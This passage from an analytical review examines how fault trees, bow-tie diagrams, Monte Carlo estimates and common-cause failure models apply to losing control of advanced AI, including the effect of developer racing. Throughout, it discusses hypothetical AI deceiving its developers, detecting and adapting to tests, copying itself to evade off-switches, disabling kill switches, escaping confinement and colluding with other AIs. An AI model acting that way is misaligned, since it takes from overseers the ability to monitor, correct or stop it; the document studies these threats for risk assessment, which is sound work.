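| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Human attempts at safe goals fail | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Baum and colleagues inferred the probabilities from Bostrom's and Goertzel's published arguments and chose the weights by their own judgment; neither expert supplied these numbers. The catastrophe probability is about 0.51 in Bostrom's column and 0.1 in Goertzel's. The result is about 0.25 with the weights in the table and about 0.26 with equal weights.

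The table also shows where the fivefold gap comes from. Bostrom's figure is 1.2 times Goertzel's for containment, 2.25 times for human attempts at safe goals and 1.9 times for the AI's own goals. Most of the gap would therefore remain even if the two men agreed about the treacherous turn.

Baum and colleagues sided with Goertzel on containment partly because the AIs of 2017 were nowhere near able to outwit people by lying. That evidence is now out of date. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) reports that testers increasingly struggle with models that can detect a test and adapt to it. Yet putting all the weight on Bostrom's position for containment would raise the total only from 0.25 to 0.30, because Baum and colleagues assumed that this dispute changes P₃ by 0.1. Anyone who thinks deception matters more than that has more reason to dispute the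 0.1 than the weights.

Baum and colleagues warn that their estimates took little effort and could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They consider 0.25 probably too high, mainly because it is uncertain whether anyone will create a seed AI. Weighting each condition separately also treats the three disputes as unrelated. Giving half the weight to each expert's whole view would produce about 0.31 instead of 0.26.

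The values also depend on circumstances, such as how hard people try to give the AI safe goals. If a race made developers try less hard, P₄ would rise, but the formula would not show that the race was the cause.

The follow-up also revealed an arrow missing from ASI-PATH, in which confinement points only to the ASI's escape. Barrett and Baum had said their arrows were not exhaustive. Baum and colleagues add that an isolated AI may have less chance to learn human values from people, so strong confinement could lower P₃ and raise P₄. Bostrom has favoured strict isolation, while Goertzel has argued that an open project would be safer.

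Their positions fit the numbers in the table. If P₄ is already 0.9, confinement can raise it only to 1, so confinement is certain to reduce the risk if it cuts P₃ from 0.6 to below 0.54 and changes nothing else. If P₄ is 0.4, it could more than double, so confinement would be certain to reduce the risk only if it cut P₃ from 0.5 to below 0.2. Baum and colleagues did not estimate the size of either effect.

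### Organisational and social causes in recent frameworks

ASI-PATH seems to have had few direct successors. Recent work still breaks catastrophes into pathways, but much of it does without the gates.

Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a conventional fault tree can fall short because AI systems lack well-understood components and may discover ways of failing that the analyst did not include. ASI-PATH accommodates such discoveries by using broadly defined events. Any new way for an ASI to get out of confinement still counts as an escape, so the tree remains correct, but the probability of "the ASI escapes" may be almost as hard to estimate as that of the catastrophe.

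Their own framework adapts probabilistic risk assessment, the method used in the 1975 reactor study. Assessors consider four categories: the system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge, its "affordances" (the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act) and the areas of life where harm could occur. They take one aspect at a time and ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed fixed. Then they trace pathways forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.

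Analysts give each pathway one band for likelihood and another for severity, each typically an order of magnitude wide, and record their evidence and assumptions. The uncertainty grows quickly when probabilities are multiplied. If an analyst knows each of three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, their product could lie anywhere within a factor of a thousand. Jackson and colleagues call the framework robust and defensible, but they include Wisakanto, who helped develop it.

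Wisakanto and colleagues treat society mainly as the place where harm spreads, and pay close attention to how a technical problem can grow as it passes through economic, legal and social systems. None of their four main categories covers the developer's own organisation, with its deadlines, incentives and competitors. An assessor could mention a rushed release among the assumptions behind an estimate, but the likelihood band would not show the effect of competition separately. They may have left the organisation out partly in reaction to existing standards, which they criticise for concentrating on organisational processes and deferring to model providers' priorities.

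*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) classifies organisational practices that contributed to past disasters and looks for the same practices in AI development. An analyst could use this classification to choose upstream conditions for a fault tree, but would still need to work out which failures each condition affects and by how much. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) presents a quantitative model, but treats the main terms in its formula as independent and leaves correlation between them to future work.

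Other researchers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for unsafe actions by the people or systems that control a process. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to a company developing advanced AI. A controller may act unsafely because its information is late or wrong, or despite having accurate information. It may also give the right instruction that no one carries out. An executive who approves a release after seeing a failed test would be acting unsafely despite accurate information, so STPA can include a decision made under competitive pressure even when every device works.

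However, the six losses in that analysis are losses to the developer and its executives. They include loss of revenue, reputation, legal standing and control over the company's internal infrastructure or code. An arms race that harmed everyone else would fall within the analysis only if it also caused one of the six losses.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give competition the most prominent place. They treat organisational failure and competitive deployment as separate pathways to catastrophe, alongside misaligned AI and harmful human use. They assign no probabilities and reject a single formula that multiplies the same factors for every pathway, because an organisational failure may depend more on incentives than on how autonomous the AI is.

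That makes racing visible, but the four pathways overlap, as do the four causes listed by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that the pathways interact and say that each step in a pathway needs its own evidence. They also give an illustrative sequence of failed barriers, which lists governance failure alongside failures of alignment, evaluation and containment.

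## Bow-tie diagrams and event trees of losing control of AI

Bow-tie analysts in the chemical industry have rules for whether something as broad as governance can count as a barrier. These rules matter more once an analyst quantifies the diagram, because the calculation multiplies the failure probabilities of everything the analyst has called a barrier.

### Barriers and the conditions that weaken them

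CCPS and the Energy Institute require a barrier to be effective, independent and auditable. A barrier to the left of the top event must be able to stop a threat completely on its own, while one to the right may only limit the damage. Two barriers on the same path are independent if no significant common fault would weaken both.

An active barrier also has to detect a problem, decide what to do and act. An emergency valve is therefore only part of a barrier, which also needs a pressure sensor and a controller to close the valve. Under these rules, most threats have between one and five barriers. As a warning, CCPS and EI reproduce a drilling contractor's diagram with 20 supposed barriers on the left and 32 on the right.

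Koessler and Schuett sketch a bow-tie diagram for an AI company whose top event is a model copying itself during or just after training. The model might have access to spare hardware or persuade someone to provide it. The preventive measures are isolating the computers from outside networks and requiring several people to approve access. If the model does copy itself, the copies may evade the off-switch, and the company may not know whether it has found them all. Koessler and Schuett suggest detecting copies automatically. Under the chemical industry's rules, detection would be only part of a barrier, because somebody still has to delete the copies.

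Upstream conditions normally enter a bow-tie as degradation factors, which weaken or defeat a barrier. CAA's *Escalation factors*, guidance from the UK's aviation regulator that uses an older name for them, gives the example of a car on a busy motorway. A tyre bursts, and the driver should steer into the skid but doesn't know how. Under the guidance, the driver's ignorance is a degradation factor because it cannot directly cause the loss of control, whereas a condition that could would be a threat. This comes close to the screening-off test, because ignorance of skids makes no difference to a driver who steers correctly anyway.

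Driving lessons would be a degradation control. Such a control sits between the degradation factor and the barrier and does not have to meet the full standard for barriers.

### Racing as a degradation factor

Suppose the top event is that an AI system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot readily stop it. The threat is that training has given the system goals its developer did not intend, and testing before release is the barrier. Racing belongs below the barrier, like the shortened schedule in the cyberattack example:

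```
unintended goals ---> [pre-release testing] ---> LOSS OF CONTROL
                               ^
                               |
                   [minimum testing period]
                               ^
                               |
                     race to release first
```

Racing can weaken every part of this barrier. Testers have fewer days to detect a problem, executives may decide to release the system despite a bad result, and staff may be unable to stop a launch that the company has already announced. A minimum testing period protects only detection, so protecting the decision would take another measure, perhaps an outside body with the power to block the release.

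"Race to release first" is still too vague for the CAA, which wants a degradation factor to state how or why the control gets worse. "A rival's launch date cuts testing from eight weeks to two" would be better. For a broad condition that matters in many places, such as staff fatigue, the CAA recommends a separate bow-tie. A bow-tie for racing might have "the developer releases a system before finishing its safety tests" as its top event and a rival's launch as a threat. An enforced law against early release could then count as a barrier, because it could stop that event by itself.

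Racing weakens many barriers at once, so without the separate diagram it would have to appear under each of them. The chemical industry has the same problem with training, audits and maintenance. CCPS and EI say that these influence many or all of the barriers but are not barriers themselves, and that attaching them everywhere would clutter the diagram. In their example, an alarm that should stop a tank from overflowing could fail because nobody inspected it, or because a worker set it up wrongly after maintenance. The company handles both possibilities in its safety management system, which it documents separately.

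That works in a chemical plant because the same company runs the plant and the management system. Nobody runs a management system for competition between AI developers, so an analyst who follows the advice about clutter may remove it from the diagram because it affects so many barriers, and not record it anywhere else. The independence rule gives a reason to keep it. If the same deadline weakens both testing and monitoring, they have a common fault and shouldn't count as two independent barriers.

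Koessler and Schuett consider bow-ties unsuitable for risks with complex interactions, such as competitive dynamics. They argue that the diagram assumes a linear chain and ignores interactions between causes, consequences and controls. *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method*, an abstract from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, rejects that premise and treats a bow-tie as a summary of the controls an organisation relies on, "whatever the causal mechanisms involved".

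This defence is sound when people use the diagram to organise a discussion. The interview script in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of developers who build AI agents, has each developer put one risk at the centre and list its causes, technical or not, then describe the controls the team applied and the trade-offs those controls involved. A developer can talk about a launch deadline without saying how it interacts with anything else. But an analyst who multiplies probabilities along a path has to assume something about those interactions.

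### The moment at which people lose control

A bow-tie also needs a definite event at its centre. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. They distinguish three degrees:

- "deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain
- "bounded" loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain
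- "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction

The right side of the diagram depends on whether the central event is a bounded or a strict loss of control. People can still try to isolate the system or shut it down after a bounded loss, but no barrier on that side would help after a strict one. Gradual disempowerment fits the diagram even less well because, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, it need not involve a discrete catastrophe.

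Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, but their account of how control could fail is easy to draw as a bow-tie. They expect economic and strategic pressure to lead people to use AI for higher-stakes work, with wider access and fewer restrictions. Society could then reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misaligned goals or an ordinary malfunction. In a bow-tie, the trigger would be the threat, limits on access and permissions would be barriers, and the pressure to relax those limits would be a degradation factor.

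A bow-tie diagram cannot show the logic of some arguments about risk. *Embedding safety in ML development*, an online post, uses one for misaligned AI agents and names two threats, "optimization" and "influence". It argues that eliminating either would be enough for safety. On that argument, both threats must be present for harm to occur, which requires an AND gate, but separate threats in a bow-tie act as inputs to an OR gate.

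### A bow-tie with probabilities

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI*, a June 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, quantifies a bow-tie diagram. The top event is humans losing control, by 2070, of an advanced AI that can pursue its own strategies. The diagram has 17 barriers across six threats and another 13 across six consequences.

Each threat has a probability, and each barrier has a probability of failing when people need it. The probability of a path is the product of these numbers. One threat is deceptive alignment, in which an AI appears to share its developers' goals while holding others. The preprint gives it a probability of 0.20. The barriers are training the AI to accept correction, which fails with probability 0.6, monitoring and inspection of its internal workings (0.5), and alignment techniques meant to keep working as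 systems grow more capable (0.45). The path therefore has probability

0.20 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.027.

The same calculation with the most likely values in the appendix gives the other five paths:

| Threat | Probability of threat | Barriers and their failure probabilities | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 0.15 | containment 0.6, compute controls 0.4, alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.6% |
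| Power-seeking | 0.18 | adversarial testing and audits 0.5, international governance 0.55, compute controls 0.4 | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment | 0.20 | training to accept correction 0.6, monitoring 0.5, alignment techniques 0.45 | 2.7% |
| Irreversible lock-in of values | 0.12 | oversight and value updates 0.55, monitoring 0.5, alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.5% |
| Subverted off-switch | 0.14 | hardware failsafe 0.65, redundant kill switches 0.6, compute controls 0.4 | 2.2% |
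| Malicious misuse | 0.10 | access control 0.45, international governance 0.55 | 2.5% |

Before rounding, the paths add up to 12.4 per cent. Adding them assumes that no two paths succeed together. An OR gate with independent paths would give 11.8 per cent, so the assumption barely changes the total. It is harder to defend as a description of the threats, because an AI might deceive its developers to disable its off-switch, and the model would count that episode on two paths. The subverted off-switch also looks more like a failed barrier than a threat, since people need the switch only after something else has gone wrong.

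The preprint represents uncertainty by giving every input a low, a most likely and a high value. For deceptive alignment, these are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30. In each run, a computer draws a value for every input, with values near the most likely one coming up most often, and calculates the probability of losing control. Over 1,000 runs, the median was 12.8 per cent, and 90 per cent of the results lay between 11.3 and 14.4 per cent. The median is slightly above 12.4 per cent because four of the six threat ranges extend further above the most likely value than below it.

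### Governance as a barrier, and racing in the notes

International governance appears on two of the paths to loss of control, and compute controls, which limit the computing power available for AI, appear on three. The calculation treats both the same way as a kill switch, multiplying by one number for each.

International governance would probably not qualify as a barrier under the chemical industry's rules, because a treaty cannot by itself stop an AI that is acquiring resources. A treaty works by requiring someone to test the system, restrict it or switch it off, so it is closer to a control that supports other barriers. Compute controls are more likely to qualify, because they can prevent a training run that would produce a dangerous system.

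Governance and compute controls are probably not independent either. The preprint's notes on compute controls assume global enforcement, and an international agreement is the obvious way to get it. On the power-seeking path, the model multiplies their failure probabilities, 0.55 and 0.4, to get a 0.22 probability that both fail. If compute controls failed only when governance had also failed, this probability would be 0.4, and the path's probability would rise from 2.0 to 3.6 per cent.

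Racing appears in the appendix notes that justify the model's inputs, but it is not among the threats, barriers or consequences, and the model has no degradation factors. According to one note, redundant kill switches may fail in races. Race dynamics also appear in the notes on two barriers to the right of the top event. Racing has therefore influenced some of the failure probabilities, but a reader cannot tell by how much, or work out what would happen if the race slowed down.

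*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay based on a 2026 talk by a former risk modeller at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that disasters never have a single root cause and that even sudden ones have a build-up. An analyst who held this view would start with the build-up, which the preprint leaves out because it begins each path with a threat and a fixed probability.

### Sensitivity to the inputs

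To see which inputs matter most, the preprint moves one group at a time to the bottom and top of its ranges and leaves the others at their base values:

- All six threat probabilities together take the result from 8.2 to 17.9 per cent.
- Alignment techniques take it from about 11.5 to 14.1 per cent.
- International governance changes it by about 5 to 6 per cent in relative terms, or roughly 0.7 percentage points either way. Off-switches have a similar effect.
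- Access control changes it by around 4 per cent in relative terms.

Governance has a small effect in this test mostly because the test varies its failure probability only between 0.45 and 0.65, so the result doesn't show that governance matters little. Governance also appears on only two paths. With everything else at its most likely value, governance that never failed would reduce the total from 12.4 to 8.0 per cent, and governance that always failed would raise it to 16.1 per cent.

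The list also leaves out compute controls. Moving them across their range of 0.3 to 0.5 on all three paths would change the total by almost 12 per cent in relative terms, slightly more than the 10.5 per cent for alignment techniques. On the preprint's own numbers, compute controls, a policy measure, should therefore have ranked second, after the threat probabilities. This ranking doesn't show that they work better than alignment research, because it depends on the ranges the preprint chose and on how many paths it gave them.

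### Why the interval is so narrow

The 90 per cent interval spans 3.1 percentage points, while changing the threat probabilities alone moves the result by almost ten points. The preprint presents the narrow interval as a sign of consistency, but it is narrow mostly because every input is drawn independently. In a typical run, some threat probabilities are high and others low, so the differences largely cancel. All six fall below their medians in only one run in 64, and they almost never approach the bottom of their ranges together.

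But the reasons for doubt about these threats are connected. Someone who thinks highly capable AI is unlikely before 2070 should lower most of the six probabilities at once. If the threat probabilities rose and fell together while the barriers still varied independently, the interval would run from roughly 9.5 to 16.5 per cent.

The barriers have the same problem, because alignment techniques appear on three paths and the simulation draws a separate value for each. In a single run they might fail with probability 0.37 against self-improvement and 0.53 against deception, although the preprint gives both the same range and largely the same justification. Using one value per run for each barrier that appears on several paths would make the interval about a fifth wider, which matters less than the connection between the threats.

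These corrections would widen the interval without moving its centre much. But when barriers on the same path tend to fail together, as in the example of governance and compute controls, the probability of the path itself rises. The preprint acknowledges that assuming independence may underestimate such failures.

### What the severity score measures

The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, and its abstract describes this score as conditional on losing control. If that description were right, the aftermath of losing control would usually be mild. The preprint concludes this and compares the barriers to safety nets that catch about 75 per cent of the potential harm.

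The method calculates the probability of each consequence by multiplying the probability of losing control by the failure probabilities of the barriers against that consequence. It then multiplies each of the six probabilities by the severity of the consequence and adds up the results. The score therefore already accounts for the roughly 87 per cent chance that people never lose control.

The published score of 1.85 is not conditional on losing control, which can be checked using the figures in the appendix. The consequence called "human marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction" has severity 10 and three barriers, which fail with probabilities 0.7, 0.65 and 0.5. Given a loss of control, this consequence alone contributes 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.5 × 10 ≈ 2.3, which is more than 1.85. All six consequences together contribute about 14.1. Multiplying that by 0.128, the probability of losing control,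 gives about 1.8, close to the published score.

The conditional figure of 14.1 is no better as a severity score, because it is above the top of the scale. It is that high because the consequences on the right side of the model can happen together, unlike the branches of a usual event tree, which exclude one another. Their probabilities given a loss of control add up to 1.6.

If the six consequences are independent, the model implies an 85 per cent chance that at least one occurs once people lose control, and all six have severities between 7 and 10. The model's inputs therefore count against the reassuring conclusion about the aftermath, which comes from misreading the score.

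The right side also uses the same failure probabilities whichever threat led to the loss of control, which assumes that the top event screens off the threats from the consequences. That assumption is doubtful for the emergency shutdown, which has a 0.7 probability of failure in the model. A shutdown seems much less likely to work if people lost control because an AI had disabled its off-switches than if they lost it through human misuse.

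Comparisons between the 12.8 per cent estimate and others must also account for what each one assumes and counts. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay with its own scenario model, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at about 6 per cent, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by 2070. The 12.8 per cent estimate doesn't depend on that assumption and counts every loss of control, including those that people survive. The essay also estimates a further 6 per cent probability of AI catastrophes without loss of control, so about half of its total estimated risk would fall outside this bow-tie.

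### The case for a calculation that others can redo

The preprint defends the method as transparent and reproducible, with a structure that others can refine as new data and expert judgments arrive. It also claims to be the first public, fully quantified bow-tie for losing control of AI. The argument for transparency has some force. Readers can see the problems with the severity score and the missing compute controls because the preprint lists its inputs and formulas. If an expert announced a 13 per cent chance without them, critics would have nothing to check.

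Replacing an input is also easy. A reader who expects alignment techniques to fail nine times in ten can double the probabilities of three paths, which raises the total from 12.4 to 18.2 per cent. Estimating the effect of racing is harder, because the reader would need to decide which of the 17 failure probabilities on the left racing changes, then re-estimate each of those with and without a race.

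## What a shared upstream condition does to the probabilities

Racing can weaken several barriers at once, so an analyst needs to know how often the barriers fail together as well as how often each one fails. Suppose that a catastrophe happens only if testing, a filter, and monitoring after release all fail, and that each fails in one project out of five. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.2³ = 0.008. These numbers are invented, like those for the cyberattack.

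Now suppose that racing has probability 0.5. Each barrier fails with probability 0.35 under racing and 0.05 without it. The overall rate for each barrier is still 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.2, but all three fail with probability

0.5 × 0.35³ + 0.5 × 0.05³ = 0.0215,

which is about 2.7 times as high. Nobody could discover this by studying the barriers one at a time, because each barrier has the same record in both cases.

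| Barriers that fail | Probability if failures are independent | Probability if racing affects all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5120 | 0.5660 |
| One | 0.3840 | 0.2895 |
| Two | 0.0960 | 0.1230 |
| All three | 0.0080 | 0.0215 |

The average project has 0.6 failures in both columns. Racing concentrates the failures in the same projects, so more projects have none and more have two or three. 99.7 per cent of catastrophes happen under racing.

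### When one failure is enough

If any one of the three failures would cause the harm, an OR gate joins them, and assuming independence overstates the probability of harm instead of understating it. Independence gives 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, while the example with racing gives 1 − 0.566 = 0.434. Racing still raises the probability that at least one barrier fails, from 0.143 to 0.725. The average of those two probabilities is below 0.488 because failures tend to occur together in the same projects, so the same average number of failures affects fewer projects.

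The two errors differ greatly in size. Treating the inputs of an OR gate as independent can overstate the result by a factor no larger than the number of inputs, which is three here. An AND gate has no such limit. Three barriers that each fail with probability 0.01 would fail together once in a million cases if they were independent and once in a hundred if they always failed together. A bow-tie with several barriers on each path and several paths to the top event contains both errors, and the understatement along the paths can easily be the larger one. (The narrow interval of the 2026 bow-tie came from a related assumption, that the uncertainties about its inputs were independent.)

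### The general formula

For any number of barriers, the analyst works out the result separately for each state of the shared condition and averages over the states:

P(all fail) = Σₛ P(s) × P(F₁ | s) × … × P(Fₙ | s)

P(at least one fails) = 1 − Σₛ P(s) × [1 − P(F₁ | s)] × … × [1 − P(Fₙ | s)]

Here F₁ to Fₙ are the failures and s is a state, such as "racing" or "no racing". A state can also combine several conditions, such as intense racing with weak regulation. Multiplying the failure probabilities within each state assumes that the state screens off the failures from one another, so that once the analyst knows whether the developer is racing, learning that a test failed does not change the probability that the filter fails.

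An event tree gives the same answer if its later probabilities account for the earlier failures. A failed test raises the probability of racing from 0.5 to 0.875, so the filter then fails with probability 0.3125 instead of 0.2. If the filter fails too, the probability of racing rises to 0.98 and monitoring fails with probability 0.344. The product 0.2 × 0.3125 × 0.344 is again 0.0215. An analyst who writes 0.2 at every fork has made an error in the probabilities, not in the structure of the tree.

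The effect of a shared condition depends on how much it changes the failure probabilities. In each row below, every barrier fails 20 per cent of the time overall.

| Probability of racing | Failure probability under racing | Failure probability without racing | Probability that all three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.0095 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.0215 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.0305 |
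| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

A mild condition barely changes the chance that all the barriers fail, while a rare but severe one can raise it more than a common one. The effect also grows with the number of barriers. With the original numbers, ten barriers would all fail about 135 times as often as independence implies, because under racing each extra barrier cuts the risk to 35 per cent of its previous level, rather than the 20 per cent that independence assumes.

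A condition can also help one barrier and harm another. Baum and colleagues suggested this about strict confinement of an AI, which may make escape harder but also make it harder to teach the AI safe goals. If a condition determines which of two barriers fails with probability 0.35 and which with 0.05, both fail with probability 0.0175. Assuming independence would give 0.04 if each barrier is equally likely to be the weaker one. Whether that assumption overstates or understates the chance that both fail therefore depends on how the common cause affects each barrier.

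### The beta factor

Engineers often skip the list of states and use a single number, the beta factor. It is the share of a component's failures that strike every component in its group together. If each component fails with total probability Q, the shared part is βQ and the independent part is (1 − β)Q. The probability that three components all fail is then roughly

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]³.

With Q = 0.2, a β of about 0.076 gives the same 0.0215 as the racing example. The shortcut is useful in industries that have a lot of information about how often a component fails but little about how often several fail together. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) argues this for a model closely related to the beta factor, and adds that a full model of the shared causes could make such shortcuts obsolete if there were enough information to build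 one.

The fitted β is reliable only for the calculation it was fitted to. For a given pair of barriers, a β of 0.076 implies that both fail with probability 0.049, whereas the racing model gives 0.0625. If racing stopped, each barrier would fail with probability 0.05 and all three with probability 0.000125. An analyst who updated Q to 0.05 but kept the old β would estimate the probability of all three failing at 0.0039, about 31 times too high, because β would still include joint failures that occurred only because of racing.

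An analyst without records of joint failures can estimate β from a checklist. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses one for the digital systems that control nuclear plants. The assessor grades eight features of a design and its makers, including separation, testing and "safety culture", from A (worst) to E (best). Each grade carries a number of points, and β is the total divided by a constant. For hardware, an A on every feature gives a β of 0.3.

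Their case study covers eight identical processors in a system that shuts down a reactor. For failures that strike all eight, β was 0.045 for hardware and 0.429 for software, which was the same program on every processor. When failures shared within pairs of processors are also counted, only 0.3 per cent of a processor's software failures are independent of the others. Eight copies of one program therefore provide very little redundancy against a fault in that program.

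### Models that name the cause

A β of 0.045 could come from poor separation, poor testing or anything else on the checklist. In *Extending the Alpha Factor Model*, O'Connor and Mosleh note, among other limits, that such ratios assume every cause of failure can spread through the whole group, and that analysts using them can't learn anything from knowing what caused a particular failure. Their alternative splits failures by cause. It multiplies the share of failures due to each cause by the chance that a failure of that kind spreads, and counts only the causes that two components have in common.

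In their example, three pumps and two generators supply a cooling system. Two pumps with the same maintenance team and location share 3.9 per cent of their failures, while two with only an installation procedure in common share 0.1 per cent. The generators share 2 per cent of their failures, but the chance of both failing together makes up 72 per cent of the system's total failure probability of 0.000167. Ignoring shared causes would put that total at 0.000048, less than a third as much. The inputs are illustrative, but the pattern is general. The probability of two independent failures is the product of two small numbers, so even a small fraction of shared failures can outweigh it.

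The shared cause can break each component in a different way. Kelly, Shen and colleagues (2010), in *Common-Cause Failure Treatment in Event Assessment*, describe poor maintenance that breaks a valve part in one emergency generator and something different in another. Similarly, a race can lead one team to shorten its tests and another to postpone its work on a filter. An investigator who looked only for matching faults would miss the shared cause.

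Kelly and colleagues replace the fixed ratio with a Bayesian network in which nine causes, such as a design error or an inadequate procedure, point to both generators. Suppose one generator has failed and an engineer wants to know how likely the other is to fail. With Kelly and colleagues' illustrative numbers, the standard method gives 3 per cent if the cause could be shared and 0.49 per cent if it couldn't. The network gives 0.95 per cent after a design error and 0.84 per cent after an inadequate procedure. The engineer can use these cause-specific probabilities to decide what to fix. Kelly and colleagues complain that risk analysts had long told engineers that common causes matter without being able to tell them where to start.

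### Management as an upstream condition

Some causes of failure lie further upstream than maintenance. In *The SAM Framework*, Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996) argue that classical risk analysis concentrates on the physical system and so leaves out the causes of the human errors that damage it. Their System-Action-Management method has three levels: an ordinary risk analysis of the system, the decisions and actions that change the probabilities in that analysis, and the management factors that influence those decisions and actions.

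The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, written in response to a study of oil shipping in Alaska, uses the example of a ship that loses propulsion and runs aground. The system level covers the sequence of events from the loss of power through drifting and grounding to the oil spill. At the action level, faulty maintenance makes the loss of power more likely, and the crew's skill affects both control of the drift and the chance of grounding. At the management level, time and budget affect maintenance, and personnel policy affects skill. The crew's skill is a common cause because a lack of it makes failure more likely at two successive steps.

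The middle level can change the numbers even when the condition at the top stays the same. In the three-barrier example, suppose that a developer under racing cuts the schedule with probability 0.75. A barrier fails with probability 0.45 on a cut schedule and 0.05 otherwise, which gives the earlier average of 0.35 under racing. If a separate manager decides on the schedule for each barrier, all three fail with probability 0.0215 as before. If one executive decides for all three, the probability is

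0.5 × (0.75 × 0.45³ + 0.25 × 0.05³) + 0.5 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.034,

or more than four times the 0.008 for independent failures. Racing no longer screens off the failures from one another, because a failed test is now evidence that the executive cut the schedule for everything. The diagram needs a node for the executive's decision as well as one for the race.

Paté-Cornell and Murphy applied the method to three very different cases: the Piper Alpha oil platform, the space shuttle's heat shield, and the risks to patients under anaesthesia. The Piper Alpha study covered operations management problems as well as the risk of fire on offshore platforms. Across these cases, they observed that informal rewards were important, that uncertainty was difficult to communicate, and that people took short cuts when time or money ran low. A developer that praises teams for launching on time but doesn't reward them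 for finding a reason to delay would fit this pattern.

In their framework, the National Academies also warn against assigning each cause a fixed share of the risk. The Alaskan study had assumed that human error accounts for 80 per cent and technical failure for 20. But an analyst who looks far enough back can trace almost any technical failure to somebody's decision, so the same error may be counted twice, once as a human cause and again as the technical failure it produced. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside also list overlapping causes, which could be double counted in the same way.

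Hybrid causal logic, developed at the University of Maryland, lets analysts add these upper levels to an existing fault tree. Kelly and colleagues describe it as linking events in the event trees and fault trees to a Bayesian network. For the three barriers, the tree would keep its AND gate, and the network would include racing, with an arrow to each failure. Analysts have to calculate the tree once for each state of racing and then average the results. If they instead copied each barrier's overall probability from the network into the tree, all three would be 0.2 and the result would again be 0.008.

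A simpler addition is possible when a cause triggers failures outright. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes software that lets analysts name a common cause, such as debris from a burst aircraft engine, and list the faults it sets off. The software treats all other faults as independent. Racing fits this format poorly because it makes a failed test more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

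### Putting a number on safety culture

All these methods require someone to assess the organisation. In the hardware checklist used by Bao and colleagues, the worst grade for safety culture carries 1,500 points and the best carries 5. The processors in their case study got the best grade. With the worst grade and nothing else changed, the hardware β would rise from 0.045 to 0.075, an increase of about two thirds. Reliability engineers chose the weights for the original checklist. Bao and colleagues altered them for software and call the result a preliminary solution. Two honest assessors could easily disagree by a grade or two after visiting the same company.

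Paté-Cornell and Murphy acknowledge that the links between their three levels are hard to quantify. Their estimates are coarse, based on statistics where they could find any but most often on expert opinion. An AI developer could record how many days each test took and how often an executive overruled the testers. Competitive pressure is harder to measure because it has no natural unit, and the staff who feel it most may be the least willing to report it.

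Leaving the organisation out is no more neutral, however, because it amounts to assuming that the organisation has no effect on whether failures coincide. Touzet and colleagues say that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events. Besides Bayesian networks, they suggest copulas, mathematical functions that describe how quantities vary together without assuming what causes what. A copula could also raise the 0.008 to 0.0215, but like the beta factor, it would not show that racing was responsible.

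### Failure modes shared by alignment techniques

AI developers often defend the use of several imperfect safeguards by comparing them to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines how far this comparison holds for techniques meant to make AI systems behave as people intend. If ten techniques each failed independently with probability 0.1, all ten would fail in one case in ten billion. If they always failed together, the probability of all ten failing would be 0.1.

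Much weaker connections can also make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose a condition with probability 0.01 makes all ten techniques fail, and that they are otherwise independent. Each can still have an overall failure probability of 0.1, but the probability that all ten fail is 0.01, a hundred million times what it would be if they were fully independent. Adding an eleventh technique with the same weakness would barely reduce that probability.

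Dung and Mai compare seven techniques:

- **RLHF**: people rate a system's outputs, and training reinforces the ones they prefer.
- **RLAIF**: another AI does the rating, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong**: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system.
- **Debate**: two systems argue in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering**: researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty.
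- **Scientist AI**: developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification**: a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger AI.

They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, which makes it closer to an upstream condition than to a direct failure. They list seven: unwillingness or inability to accept the burden of safety measures (the "safety tax"), extreme or sudden gains in ability, deception that emerges early in training, collusion between AIs, emergent misalignment (in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in general), tasks that are about as hard to check as to do, and dangerous generalisation from safety training to new situations.

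| Technique | Safety tax | Ability gains | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to check | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
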